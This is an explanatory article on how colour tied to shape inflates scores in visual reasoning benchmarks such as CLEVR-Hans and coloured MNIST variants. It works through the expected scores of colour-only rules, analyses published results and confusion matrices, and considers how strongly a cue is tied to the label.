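# Confounding cues in visual reasoning benchmarks: testing robustness with fixed colour-shape associations

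## How a colour tied to a shape inflates a score

A visual reasoning benchmark is a set of images with questions or class labels that researchers use to measure how well a model can recognise objects, count them, compare them or work out how they relate. The usual measure is accuracy, the share of images for which the model gives the right answer, regardless of how it got there. If an irrelevant property, such as an object's colour, happens to predict the answer, a model can score well by using that property alone and skip the reasoning. To check for this, researchers plant such a property in the images, train a model on them, and then break the link between the property and the answer at test time to see how far accuracy falls.

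Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2021), in *Right for the Right Concept*, describe a simple case. A model has to pick out the scenes that contain a large cube, and every large cube in its training images is grey. (In their version the scene must contain a large cylinder too, which makes no difference here.)

The rules "yes if there is a large cube" and "yes if there is a large grey cube" fit those images equally well. Every large cube in the training scenes is grey, so both rules answer yes when a scene has a large cube and no when it doesn't. They therefore get the same score, which can't show which rule the model uses. The rules give different answers only when a large cube of another colour appears. A new test might use eight colours, including grey, equally often, with one large cube in half of its scenes and none in the other half. The grey-cube rule would be right on all the scenes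 without a large cube and on an eighth of the rest, for a score of 56.25%, while the large-cube rule would still score 100%.

When each shape occurs in only one colour, nothing in the training data favours a rule based on shape over one based on colour. *Learning Not to Learn* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a diagram of handwritten digits on two axes, shape and colour. Many different boundaries separate the training digits perfectly, and some of them follow colour alone, so Kim and colleagues call the learning problem ill-posed. They also expect a network to rely on colour, because colour is easy to extract from an image. That guess is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the diagram.

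The **target feature** is the property the task should depend on, which here is being a large cube. A **confounding cue**, or cue, is a property that is irrelevant to the task but predicts the answer in the training data. Here, the cue is the colour grey. The statistical link between cue and answer is a **spurious correlation**, because it holds in the data but isn't part of the task. A **shortcut** is a decision rule that uses the cue in place of the target feature. Finding a spurious correlation in the data doesn't prove that a model has learned a shortcut, since a model trained on confounded images may still use shape. A rule can also combine the cue with the target feature, as the grey-cube rule does. A pure colour rule, "yes if anything is grey", would fail in training on any scene that contained a small grey sphere but no large cube.

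Researchers often call a model that is right for such a reason a "Clever Hans", after a horse of the early 1900s that appeared to answer arithmetic questions. Careful observation showed that Hans was reacting to cues from the people watching him.

### The CLEVR image world

*CLEVR* (Johnson, Li and colleagues, 2016) is a dataset of 100,000 artificial images and about a million questions about them. Its name, short for Compositional Language and Elementary Visual Reasoning, is a homage to the horse Hans. The images show simple solid objects on a plain surface. Each object has one of three shapes (cube, sphere, cylinder), eight colours (grey, blue, brown, yellow, red, green, purple, cyan), two sizes and two materials (shiny metal or matte rubber), which makes 3 × 8 × 2 × 2 = 96 kinds of object.

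A program first generates a description of each scene. The scene has three to ten objects, each with a random shape, size, material, colour and position, placed so that no two intersect and each is at least partly visible. Blender, a 3D graphics package, then renders the description as a picture, with small random shifts of the lights and the camera. The description accompanies the picture as a complete record of its contents.

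Johnson and colleagues wanted a benchmark with as few accidental correlations as possible, because earlier sets of questions about images had let models answer without any visual reasoning. When attributes are assigned at random, a grey object is as likely to be a cube as a red one, about one time in three, so colour carries no information about shape.

The same program makes it easy to add a correlation. Of the 96 kinds of object, 16 are large cubes (eight colours in two materials). If the program makes every large cube grey, 14 of those 16 kinds disappear from the images and the other 80 kinds stay the same. Removing the instruction brings the 14 back. Someone who collects photographs can't change the colour alone, because photographs of grey cubes would also include whatever usually accompanies them. The project page for *CLEVR* (2017) links to the code for rendering new images, and researchers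 have used the same kind of scenes for CLEVR-Hans, a dataset with planted cues, and CLEVR-CoGenT, which restricts the colours of cubes and cylinders.

### What a colour-only model scores

Before running any experiment, one can work out what a model would score if it used colour and nothing else. Say there are *k* classes and *k* equally frequent colours, and in training each class has a colour of its own. Write π(*y*) for the training colour of class *y*. Shown an object of colour *c*, the model answers with the class that had colour *c* in training. It is right exactly when *c* = π(*y*), where *y* is the true class, so

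accuracy = P(*c* = π(*y*)).

The rest depends on how the test images get their colours.

- In a **confounded split**, the training association still holds. Every object has the colour of its class, and the accuracy is 100%.
- In a **randomised split**, the program draws the colour independently of the class. Whatever the class, the right colour comes up with probability 1/*k*, so the accuracy is 1/*k*. This remains true if some classes are more common than others.
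- In a fully **swapped split**, every class takes over the training colour of a different class. Now *c* never equals π(*y*), and the accuracy is 0%.

| Test images | General case | *k* = 8 | *k* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded split | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Randomised split | 1/*k* | 12.5% | 10% |
| Fully swapped split | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last row holds only if every class changes colour. If just two of ten equally frequent classes exchange colours, the colour-only model still gets 80%, because the other eight keep theirs.

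Blind guessing also scores 1/*k*. On a randomised split with ten equally common digits, a model that answers "three" to everything gets 10%, the same as one that always follows colour. The two can be distinguished on the confounded split, where the first model still gets 10% but the second gets 100%. A model is much less likely to score 0% by accident, because it has to follow some systematic rule to be wrong every time.

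Kim and colleagues describe the difference between training and test data in terms of mutual information, which here measures how much the colour reveals about the class. They want it high in training and close to zero in the test. With *k* equally frequent colours and a perfect association, it equals log₂ *k* bits, which is 3 bits for eight colours and about 3.3 for ten. Randomising the colours reduces it to zero. A full swap that gives each class a new colour of its own does not change it, because colour still identifies the class, but the colour-only model keeps using the old pairings.

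### Coloured digits: 100% in training, 23% in the test

Before turning to more complicated scenes, Stammer and colleagues ran a small experiment of this kind on ColorMNIST, a coloured version of MNIST, the standard collection of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits. In the training set, each of the ten digits has its own colour. They trained a simple convolutional network, an image classifier that slides small learned filters across the picture. According to the technical appendix to *Right for the Right Concept*, the network had two convolutional layers and trained for 14 passes through the data. It reached 100% accuracy on the training set and 23% on the test set. They concluded that the network relied largely on colour.

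With ten colours, a network that used only colour would score 10% if the test colours were random and 0% if they were fully swapped. The network scored 23%, above both, so it did not rely on colour alone. The size of the gap depends on how the test digits were coloured, but Stammer and colleagues write only that the test set has its colours "shuffled or inverted" and never specify which applies to the 23%. The appendix gives the network and the training settings but not the test colours. The only result they label as inverted is a 31% from earlier work by other researchers.

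In that earlier work, *Interpretations are Useful* (2019), Rieger, Singh and colleagues also gave each digit one colour in training, inverted the colours in the test, and trained a standard convolutional network thirty times. Its average test accuracy was 0.2% (± 0.2), almost exactly the 0% expected from a full swap. (The 31% is their result after adding a remedy.) If a similar network gets practically nothing right on inverted colours, 23% seems too high for that test and fits a shuffled test better. Kim and colleagues, whose coloured digits Stammer and colleagues also cite, chose the test colours at random from the ten, and *Null-sampling for Interpretable and Fair Representations* (2020) does the same.

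This is an inference, and there is a small piece of evidence against it. The one mistake that Stammer and colleagues illustrate is a zero in the colour of the training nines, which the network classified as a nine. Reversing the order of the ten colours would produce exactly that pairing, but random colours would also produce it for about one zero in ten. "Shuffled" could also mean either giving every image a fresh random colour or reassigning the ten colours among the ten digits. If a reassignment happened to leave two digits with their old colours, a colour-only model would score about 20%, which is too close to 23% to rule out this reading. The script that generates the coloured digits is in Stammer and colleagues' code release and would settle the question.

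Shape decides only a minority of the network's answers, whether the test colours are random for each image or fully swapped. A crude model assumes that the network goes by shape on a share *s* of the images, always correctly, and by colour on the rest. If the colours are random, then *s* + (1 − *s*)/10 = 0.23, and *s* is about 14%. If they are fully swapped, *s* is 23%. Real networks mix both kinds of evidence within a single decision, so neither estimate means much by itself, but the network did get 77% of the test digits wrong after a perfect score in training. Stammer and colleagues report no spread across runs for the 23%, so its exact value may not be reliable.

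They also tried to see the reliance on colour directly, using Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the parts of an image with the most influence on a prediction. For the misread zero, it highlighted the pixels of the digit. Those would also be the right pixels to highlight for a network that recognised digits by shape, because they contain both the colour and the strokes. The highlighted image therefore helps explain the error only to someone who already knows which colours the training nines had.

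Kim and colleagues got clearer evidence by giving all their test digits roughly the same training colour, tabulating the answers, and repeating this for each of the other training colours. The ordinary network's answers clustered around particular digits depending on the colour, regardless of which digit was shown. Its answers followed similar patterns for the training colours of 1 and 3, which were both shades of blue-green, and the digits' shapes would not explain that similarity.

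### Why a random split cannot reveal the problem

In these experiments the researchers had to make the test images differently from the training images. Machine learning researchers ordinarily divide one pool of images at random into a training set and a test set. This reveals when a model has only memorised its training images, since it will do badly on images it hasn't seen, but it does not reveal a shortcut. If every 4 in the pool is green, every 4 in both sets is green, and "green means 4" works as well on the unseen images as on the familiar ones. In the notation above, if P(*c* = π(*y*)) is 1 in the pool, it is 1 in every subset of the pool. A weaker association carries over too. If the colour matches the class in 95% of the pool, it will match in about 95% of each set, and the colour-only model will score about 95% on both.

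Kim and colleagues ran into this when they looked for data to test their method. Benchmark designers often take great care to give the training and test sets the same distribution, which would have hidden the effect Kim's team wanted to measure. So the team tied colour to digit only in the training images, and gave each test digit a colour picked at random from the same ten. Changing the metric doesn't help, since precision and recall, two common alternatives to accuracy, also miss such mistakes, as Stammer and colleagues point out.

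Adding more data with the same colour bias does not correct an inflated score. In *REPAIR* (2019), Li and Vasconcelos trained a network on coloured digits and tested it on both a test set with the same colour bias and the original grey digits. It did poorly on the grey digits, and they note that adding more digits with the same colour bias would not solve the problem. (Grey digits are a slightly imprecise test, because a network trained only on coloured digits may also do poorly because grey is unfamiliar.) A larger test set from the same pool would only measure the inflated score more precisely. To bring the score down, the test needs **conflicting images**, in which the colour disagrees with the training association. When that association is perfect, a random split contains only **aligned** images, in which the colour agrees with the answer.

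## Choosing the cue and how strongly to tie it

Before making any conflicting images, researchers have to choose which feature will be the cue and set its **association strength**, the share of training images in which the cue takes the value tied to the answer. At 100% the association is fixed, as with the large cubes that are always grey.

The choice of cue and how strongly it is tied to the target feature both affect how to interpret a result. If a network does not use a planted cue, it may have learned the target feature, or the cue may have been hard to detect. If it does use the cue, it may have done so despite training images that contradicted the cue, or its training set may have contained no such images.

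### Which cue a network uses

One way to compare cues is to tie several of them to the label in training, then separate them in testing and see which one the network's answers follow. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, did this with DSprites, a dataset of simple shapes on a black background, to which they added colour. They used colour, shape, size and orientation, with three values each. In training, the four features always changed together, so one class might contain only small red squares within a certain range of angles. The training images therefore covered only 3 of the 81 possible combinations, and the test images covered all of them.

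For each test image, one can check whether the network's answer matches the class indicated by the colour, shape, size or orientation. A network that uses only colour matches the colour on every image and each other feature on a third of them, the chance rate for three values. A network can't match two features on every image, because most combinations of their values indicate different classes.

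Scimeca and colleagues trained a fully connected network, a small ResNet (a common type of convolutional network) and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. They repeated the training ten times with different starting weights. All three types scored close to 100% on colour. The fully connected network and the transformer scored 33.3% on every other feature, as a pure colour rule would. The ResNet also learned a little about size, shape and orientation, in that order. When Scimeca's team left colour out of the tied features, the networks relied on size instead.

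Their explanation is that colour needs a simpler rule. For each feature, they looked for the smallest ResNet that could learn it with less than 1% training error. Colour needed about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600, while even a network with 273,000 parameters failed to learn orientation. According to earlier theoretical work, randomly chosen weights are much more likely to produce a simple function than a complicated one, so training should find a colour rule first.

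In a further experiment they took ResNets that already relied on one feature, shifted the weights by a random amount, and retrained them on the ambiguous images. Networks that had relied on colour returned to it even after large shifts. Those that had relied on another feature gradually moved to colour as the shifts grew. Networks that had relied on shape kept using it under larger shifts than those that had relied on size, which reverses the order in the main experiment. Colour therefore seems to rank first reliably, but the order of shape and size depends on the measurement.

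Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, had already found a similar ranking with larger pictures. Each image showed one of ten shapes, in one of ten colours and one of ten textures. They trained two convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, on sets of 4,900 images in which two of the features predicted the label perfectly. They then froze each network and trained a linear classifier to decode the features from its activations. Colour was easier to decode than shape when both predicted the label, and shape was likewise easier than texture. In AlexNet, shape was harder to decode from some layers after training than before, although it predicted every label.

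Being able to read a feature off a network is weaker evidence of a shortcut than Scimeca's test, because the network's answers may not depend on that feature. But the ranking was the same in untrained networks, so a researcher can first compare candidate cues on an untrained network, which takes little compute.

### Predictive and available features

In all of these experiments the features were equally reliable. Hermann and Lampinen also ran one in which the easier feature was less reliable, using strings of 32 ones and zeros instead of images. Half of each string carried an easy feature that a single linear layer can extract, and the other half carried a hard one that requires combining inputs non-linearly. The hard feature agreed with the label 90% of the time, and they varied the easy feature's agreement from 50% to 100%. When the easy feature agreed 80% of the time, a small network already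 relied on it more than on the hard one, even though the hard one would have given more correct answers.

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate the two properties at work here. **Predictivity** is how often a feature indicates the correct label. **Availability** is how easily a network can extract the feature from its input. They generated data from two hidden features and made one more available by multiplying its signal. Since even an ideal classifier would make some use of both features when they are correlated, they measured the bias as

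shortcut bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the ideal classifier.

When both features were 90% predictive, the networks favoured the more available one. If its advantage in availability was large enough, they favoured it even when it was less predictive. This bias was stronger in deeper networks and slight in linear models.

According to a theoretical result in the same work, the feature with the larger product *a*μ has more influence in a simplified network with one hidden layer. Here *a* is the strength of the feature's signal, and μ grows with its predictivity. A predictivity of 90% corresponds to μ ≈ 1.28 and 85% to μ ≈ 1.04, so the less predictive feature has more influence once its signal is about 1.24 times as strong. The derivation uses several approximations and gives only the direction of the bias, so 1.24 is not a threshold to expect in a real network.

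The effect also appeared in pictures. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square, using the colour of each shape to encode one of the two features. A ResNet relied more on the circle's colour than the square's when the circle covered more pixels, even if the circle's colour was less reliable. In photographs of birds, they tied the background to the type of bird, and the network relied on the background more than an ideal classifier would. Shrinking the background or removing its colour raised accuracy on images where the background and bird type conflicted.

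*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) reports that in a set of red and green digits with an association strength of 90%, colour accounts for 25.43% of the variation in the raw pixels, and argues that networks pick up such high-variance features early in training. According to *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), the measured availability of a shortcut rises with its correlation with the label. Availability and correlation with the label may be less separate in practice than in Hermann's synthetic data, where the experimenter sets each one independently.

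The preference also depends on the network's design. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) describes networks trained on collages of a handwritten digit and a small photograph, each of which predicted the label. Networks with the standard activation function (the non-linear step between layers) tended to take the shortcut, but other activation functions could make them favour either the digit or the photograph.

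Geirhos and colleagues reported in 2019 that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, usually follow texture when the texture of one category conflicts with the shape of another. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) instead weakened one feature at a time, and found no inherent texture bias but a strong reliance on local shape. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) points out that a conflict test shows which feature a network follows when two disagree, but not how much ordinary recognition depends on each. Similarly, Scimeca's networks followed colour when it conflicted with shape, but this doesn't show how well they would have done without colour.

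Colour is still the sensible first choice of cue, since it ranked first in both comparisons that included it. Those comparisons used small networks trained from scratch, so the ranking needs to be checked on newer models. A less available cue can produce an uninformative result. In CLEVR-Hans3, the smaller version of the CLEVR-Hans dataset, Stammer and colleagues planted a second cue besides the grey cube by making the small sphere in another class always metal. Their convolutional network had trouble when the cube changed colour but apparently not when the sphere changed material, so it would have looked robust if the metal sphere had been the only cue.

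The score can also fall further when the cue is colour than when it is material, because colour can take more values. Material has just two, so in a balanced test a rule that requires metal would still match half of the spheres, while the grey-cube rule would match an eighth of the large cubes.

### A cue beside the object or on it

Some cues occupy their own part of the image. In Decoy-MNIST, a coloured spot in the corner indicates the digit, while in ColorMNIST the digit itself is coloured. Stammer and colleagues compare seven datasets with planted or known cues by whether the cue is spatially separate.

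| Dataset | Images | Classes | Position of the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToyColor | 40,000 | 2 | separate from the target |
| Decoy-MNIST | 70,000 | 10 | separate (corner spots) |
| Plant Data Set | 2,400 | 2 | separate |
| ISIC Skin Cancer | 21,000 | 2 | separate |
| ColorMNIST | 70,000 | 10 | on the same pixels |
| CLEVR-Hans3 | 13,500 | 3 | on the same pixels |
| CLEVR-Hans7 | 31,500 | 7 | on the same pixels |

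They call the first kind "visual" and the second "non-visual", which is confusing, because anyone can see the colour of a digit. They mean that a mask can cover a corner spot without touching the digit, but no mask can cover the colour of a digit and leave its shape. (They tick both columns for the CLEVR-Hans sets, though they describe the cues there as not separable in the image, and the table above follows the description.)

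A separate cue is easier to test. *Stable but Wrong* (2026) trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, to associate a patch with cars. It then compared each network's answers on 9,000 test images of other classes with and without the patch. Adding the patch changed the answer for 33.5% of the images, compared with 1.2% for networks trained without the misleading association. Since the rest of each picture stayed the same, the patch must have caused the change.

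Colour cannot be removed as simply, because a visible cube always has some colour. The experimenter can only replace grey with another colour, which may or may not have appeared in the network's training data. Methods like Grad-CAM can reveal that a network relies on a corner spot, but they have the same problem with a coloured object as with the misread zero.

A benchmark that tests whether a network recognises shapes regardless of colour has to put the cue on the object. A network that ignores spots in the corners of the image may have learned only to look at the middle, without learning to separate a cube's shape from its colour.

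### What the association strength measures

The lowest meaningful association strength depends on how many values the cue can take. Random colouring produces the tied colour 10% of the time with ten equally common colours, and 50% of the time with two. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), which reports on a ten-class set of clothing images with planted cues, accordingly uses 10% for the random condition and 50%, 80% and 95% for the associated ones.

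The colouring procedure can also change the strength by accident. If a program uses the tied colour with probability 95% and otherwise picks any of the ten colours at random, a tenth of those random picks will also be the tied colour, so the real strength is 95.5%. To get exactly 95%, the program has to choose the exceptions from the other nine colours, as Hermann and Lampinen did.

The best-known dataset with a partial association is Colored MNIST, from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019). It has two classes and two colours, unlike the similarly named ten-colour version, in which each digit had its own colour in training. Each image goes through the following steps.

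1. Digits 0 to 4 get a preliminary label of 0, and digits 5 to 9 a preliminary label of 1.
2. With a probability of 25%, the program flips this label. The result is the final label, which the network has to predict.
3. The program picks the colour that goes with the final label, then switches it with a probability of 20% in the first training set, 10% in the second and 90% in the test set.

Colour predicts the label better than shape does in training because of the order of the steps. The flips in step 2 weaken the link between shape and label, so even a perfect reader of digits would be right only 75% of the time. The program chooses the colour after the flips, so they don't weaken its link to the label. Colour agrees with the label in 80% of one training set and 90% of the other (85% overall if the two are the same size), but in only 10% of the test set.

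The switches happen independently of the flips, so the shares for the combined data follow by multiplication.

| Features that agree with the label | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape | 63.75% | 7.5% |
| Colour only | 21.25% | 2.5% |
| Shape only | 11.25% | 67.5% |
| Neither | 3.75% | 22.5% |

Colour and shape disagree in 32.5% of the training images, and colour is right in about two thirds of those. The best strategy on the training data is therefore to always follow colour, which scores 85% in training but 10% in the test.

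Arjovsky and colleagues trained an ordinary network this way, and it scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% in the test. No general rule based on digit and colour can beat 85% on average, so the extra 2.4 points probably come from memorising individual training images. When they removed the colour, the same kind of network scored 73.0% in the test, close to the maximum of 75%. The digits were therefore readable enough, but colour predicted the training labels better than digit shape did.

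### Has a model that picks colour made a mistake?

One objection is that, under a fixed association, a colour rule can fit the training data as well as a shape rule. Scimeca's training set, for example, contains the same labelled images whether the researcher intends a colour task or a shape task.

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) includes a version of Colored MNIST that reverses the roles, so that colour has the stable link to the label and the digit has the unstable one. As an abstract problem with two binary features, it is the same as the original, but here a network that learned to recognise digits would fail.

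The objection holds for fixed associations. A low score on conflicting images shows which of two rules that fit the training data the network uses, but doesn't by itself justify calling that an error. The difference can still matter a great deal in practice, since a network that detects grey is no use to someone who needs to detect cubes. But the low score is partly due to training data that never distinguished the two rules.

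When the association is only partial, some training images contradict the colour rule, and the test instead measures whether the network used those counterexamples. This works only if the target feature predicts the label better than the cue does. In Colored MNIST, colour is the better predictor, so a network trained on the two pooled training sets does better by relying on colour. The only evidence favouring shape is that its reliability stays at 75% in both sets while colour's varies, and an ordinary network has no information about which set each image came from. A benchmark with correct labels avoids this problem because shape always predicts the label and every counterexample is evidence against colour.

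The number of counterexamples can be small even when the percentage sounds generous. CLEVR-Hans3 has 3,000 training images per class. Here is how many of the large cubes in its first class would have another colour at different association strengths:

| Association strength | Grey cubes | Counterexamples | Average for each of the 7 other colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 99% | 2,970 | 30 | about 4 |
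| 95% | 2,850 | 150 | about 21 |

The three classes together have 9,000 training images. A network that always relied on grey would misclassify at most 30 of them with a 99% association, losing a third of a percentage point of accuracy, and at most 150 with a 95% association, losing 1.7 points. At 99%, it could also memorise the 30 exceptions and apply the grey rule to everything else. A partial association therefore still leaves some ambiguity, because the data rule out "always grey" but not "grey, except in these 30 images". The second rule becomes harder to justify and to learn as the number of exceptions grows.

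A small number of counterexamples can have a large effect. *Stable but Wrong* took networks that had learned the patch shortcut and updated them with 50 relevant counterexamples. The share of answers that changed when the patch appeared fell from 33.5% to about 10%, and accuracy on cars rose from 48.3% to 80.5%. Matched images without the patch also helped, but the counterexamples reduced the share by 14.6 percentage points more. The networks received these 50 images in a concentrated update after training. The same 50 might have less effect if they were scattered through thousands of ordinary images.

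Several experiments suggest that reliance on a cue changes most at high association strengths. Hermann and Lampinen varied how often a second feature matched a perfectly predictive one. Training made the second feature harder to read off the network by about the same amount at each correlation up to fairly high levels, and made it slightly easier to read only at 90%. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) offers indirect evidence from altered handwritten digits. Methods for reducing shortcuts brought no substantial gain over ordinary training up to 85%, but clearer gains at 95% and 98%. Outside vision, *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) reports that language agents clearly learned a misleading cue at 80% and above, but largely did not at 70% and below.

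These percentages don't give a common threshold, because the tasks differ in the number of values, the availability of the cue and the amount of data. But they are a reason to test at more than one strength. A network that follows colour at 100% and shape at 99% needed only a few counterexamples to resolve the ambiguity in the task, while one that still follows colour at 95% has failed to learn from 150 of them.

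## Randomising the colour at test time

The simplest way to get conflicting images is to fix the cue in the training set and draw it at random in the test set. Stammer and colleagues built CLEVR-Hans this way, using two versions of the rules that define its classes. The code repository of Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting shows the steps:

1. Write the true rule for each class, such as "a large cube and a large cylinder".
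2. Make a copy of the rules and add the cue to it: "a large grey cube and a large cylinder".
3. Generate the training and validation images from the copy.
4. Generate the test images from the true rules.

The two versions are separate files, so anyone who wants a different cue can edit them and run the program again.

CLEVR-Hans3 has three classes, and two of them have a cue.

| Class | True rule | Added in training and validation |
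|---|---|---|
| 1 | a large cube and a large cylinder | the large cube is grey |
| 2 | a small sphere and a small metal cube | the small sphere is metal |
| 3 | a large blue sphere and a small yellow sphere | nothing |

In the test images, the large cube of class 1 has a random colour and the small sphere of class 2 can be metal or rubber. Each class has 3,000 training, 750 validation and 750 test images.

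A model can't solve this task by ignoring colour or material altogether, because class 3 depends on colour and the cube in class 2 has to be metal. Colour is irrelevant only for the large cube, and material only for the small sphere.

The scenes also contain other objects, and an image may satisfy part of another class's rule. For example, a class 2 image can contain a large cube. But no image may satisfy two complete rules, because it would then have two correct answers.

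Anyone copying the procedure should check which version of the rules this restriction uses in the training images, because the published description does not specify it. If the program only excludes large *grey* cubes alongside large cylinders, a class 2 image could contain a large red cube and a large cylinder. In that case, if each scene has one to eight extra objects with random properties, nearly a quarter of the training images in classes 2 and 3 would contain a large cylinder and a large cube of another colour, but no large grey cube. Their labels would contradict the simple rule "large cube and large cylinder means class 1", so the network would fit the training data better by requiring grey. Checking every image against the true rules avoids this contradiction.

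### CLEVR-Hans7

The larger version, CLEVR-Hans7, has seven classes with the same number of images per class, which makes 21,000 training, 5,250 validation and 5,250 test images. It keeps the three classes above and adds four with more complicated rules:

- a small cyan object in front of two red objects, where the cyan object is always a cube in training but can have any shape in the test
- at least five small objects, including a green one, a brown one and a purple one
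- three spheres in the left half of the image, accompanied in 10% of cases by three metal cylinders in the right half
- three metal cylinders in the right half of the image

Stammer and colleagues count four confounded classes, but only three have a cue that changes in the test: the grey cube, the metal sphere and the cyan cube. The fourth is presumably the class with three spheres on the left. Its extra cylinders appear in 10% of the images in every split, so the test can't show whether a model relies on them. Those images also satisfy the rule of the class with three metal cylinders, so they are an exception to the ban on images that satisfy two complete class rules.

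### Scores without a remedy

Stammer and colleagues trained two kinds of model, a convolutional network (CNN) and a neuro-symbolic model. The CNN was a ResNet34 without its last six convolutional layers. In the neuro-symbolic model, a module called Slot Attention turns the image into a list of objects and their properties, and a second network, a Set Transformer, predicts the class from that list. They trained each model five times with different starting weights.

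| Model | Dataset | Validation (cue fixed) | Test (cue randomised) | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | CLEVR-Hans3 | 99.55% (± 0.10) | 70.34% (± 0.30) | 29.2 |
| Neuro-symbolic | CLEVR-Hans3 | 98.55% (± 0.27) | 81.71% (± 3.09) | 16.8 |
| CNN | CLEVR-Hans7 | 96.09% (± 0.19) | 84.50% (± 1.04) | 11.6 |
| Neuro-symbolic | CLEVR-Hans7 | 96.88% (± 0.16) | 90.97% (± 0.91) | 5.9 |

Both models scored above 96% on the validation images, where the cue still works, and both did worse once it was random.

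The neuro-symbolic model's score fell less than the CNN's, but the model had also had extra training. Stammer and colleagues had already trained its Slot Attention module with labels for the objects' properties on the original CLEVR images, where large cubes come in every colour. The stage that learned the classes then received "large", "cube" and "grey" as separate pieces of information, yet the model's score still dropped by 17 points. Good object recognition therefore doesn't prevent a shortcut, because the stage that learns the classes can still tie a class to a colour.

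The validation images also affect which model gets tested, because Stammer and colleagues kept the version with the lowest validation loss from each training run. Every large cube that defines class 1 is grey in those images, so ignoring colour does not help a version achieve a lower loss. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) recreates this difficulty when it compares remedies. Its validation data keep the spurious correlation and contain very few images that conflict with it, to match what a researcher with scarce and biased data would have. It notes that earlier evaluations often had plenty of conflicting images for tuning.

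### Reading the errors class by class

The CNN's 70% on CLEVR-Hans3 could mean that it misses about 30% of every class. A confusion matrix, which shows how often a model gives each answer for each true class, reveals something quite different. This is the one that Stammer and colleagues published for the CNN on the test images:

| True class | Answers "class 1" | Answers "class 2" | Answers "class 3" |
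|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (large cube, large cylinder) | 12% | 71% | 16% |
| 2 (small sphere, small metal cube) | 2% | 97% | 1% |
| 3 (large blue sphere, small yellow sphere) | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The CNN got about 660 of the 750 class 1 images wrong, but only about 22 of the 750 in class 2. Nearly all its errors are in class 1, the class that lost its grey cube. The CNN got only 12% of class 1 right, whereas random guessing among three answers would get 33%, so it is systematically choosing other classes.

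We can compare this with the scores that simple rules would get. Stammer and colleagues write only that the cube's colour is "shuffled randomly". We calculated the first four rows below by assuming a balanced test in which an eighth of the large cubes are grey and half of the small spheres are metal.

| Model | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rules | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
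| Demands a grey cube | 12.5% | 100% | 100% | 70.8% |
| Demands a metal sphere | 100% | 50% | 100% | 83.3% |
| Demands both | 12.5% | 50% | 100% | 54.2% |
| CNN, published matrix | 12% | 97% | 100% | 69.7% |

The CNN's scores are very close to those of a model that recognises class 1 only when the cube is grey and makes no other errors. This is hard to see in the average because class 1 makes up only a third of the test. A model that never recognised class 1 could still average 66.7%.

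The match is less exact than it looks, because the 12.5% assumes that a scene has no large grey cube other than the one that defines the class. With one to eight extra random objects, about 9% of scenes would contain another by chance, and a model that accepted any large grey cube would score about 20%. The matrix also doesn't break down the results by colour. If the CNN requires grey, it should get nearly all the grey cubes right and nearly all the others wrong, but 12% could also come from a network that does equally badly on every colour. A table of class 1 accuracy for each of the eight colours would distinguish these cases and would need no new images, since each scene comes with a description.

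For class 2, there is strong evidence that the CNN does not require the sphere to be metal. Even if all 22 errors involved rubber spheres, it would still have got about 94% of the rubber spheres right.

This doesn't prove that the CNN learned the true rule for class 2. Every image belongs to one of the three classes, so a network could recognise class 1 by the grey cube and class 3 by the blue and yellow spheres, and answer "class 2" for everything else. It would then score 100% on class 2 without using the small sphere. The matrix partly fits this explanation, because 71% of the class 1 images were classified as class 2, but 16% were classified as class 3, where this strategy would put almost none. To rule out this strategy, a researcher could add images that satisfy none of the rules and a fourth answer, "none of these".

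The neuro-symbolic model's matrix seems to come from a single, unusually good run. It shows 72% for class 1, 92% for class 2 and 99% for class 3, an average of 87.7%. But the main results give a mean of 81.71% over five runs, and a separate table gives 52.98% (± 9.60) for class 1 alone. If the matrix comes from one of those five runs, the other four must average about 48% on class 1. The CNN's results varied much less, so the choice of run hardly matters for its matrix. The mean is the better figure to use, and at 53% the neuro-symbolic model clearly doesn't require a grey cube every time. Its means also imply an average of about 96% on the other two classes, so most of its drop in accuracy comes from the grey cube as well.

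### Why the same cue did less damage among seven classes

Accuracy falls less on CLEVR-Hans7 partly because class 1 makes up only a seventh of the average. Losing 88% of class 1, as the CNN did on CLEVR-Hans3, would lower the average by 29 points with three classes but by less than 13 with seven.

However, the CNN also classified more class 1 images correctly on CLEVR-Hans7, with 43% in its published confusion matrix, compared with 12% on CLEVR-Hans3. Its errors were spread over all six other classes, and it assigned no more than 15% of class 1 images to any one of them.

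Stammer and colleagues were surprised by this and suggest that the images of the other classes made grey a weaker cue. A large grey cube can appear in those images, but never together with a large cylinder. CLEVR-Hans3 has 6,000 training images from other classes, and CLEVR-Hans7 has 18,000. If about 9% of them contain a large grey cube, then about 85% of all images with such a cube belong to class 1 in CLEVR-Hans3, but only about 65% in CLEVR-Hans7. A network trained on CLEVR-Hans7 can therefore reduce its training error more by using features besides the grey cube.

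This explanation is plausible, but it must be incomplete. The extra images also contain large cubes in the other seven colours, about seven times as many as grey ones. If a large cube is red, the image is more likely to belong to another class, so the network also learns from these images that a cube in the wrong colour is evidence against class 1. The full combination of a large grey cube and a large cylinder is still a perfect predictor in both datasets.

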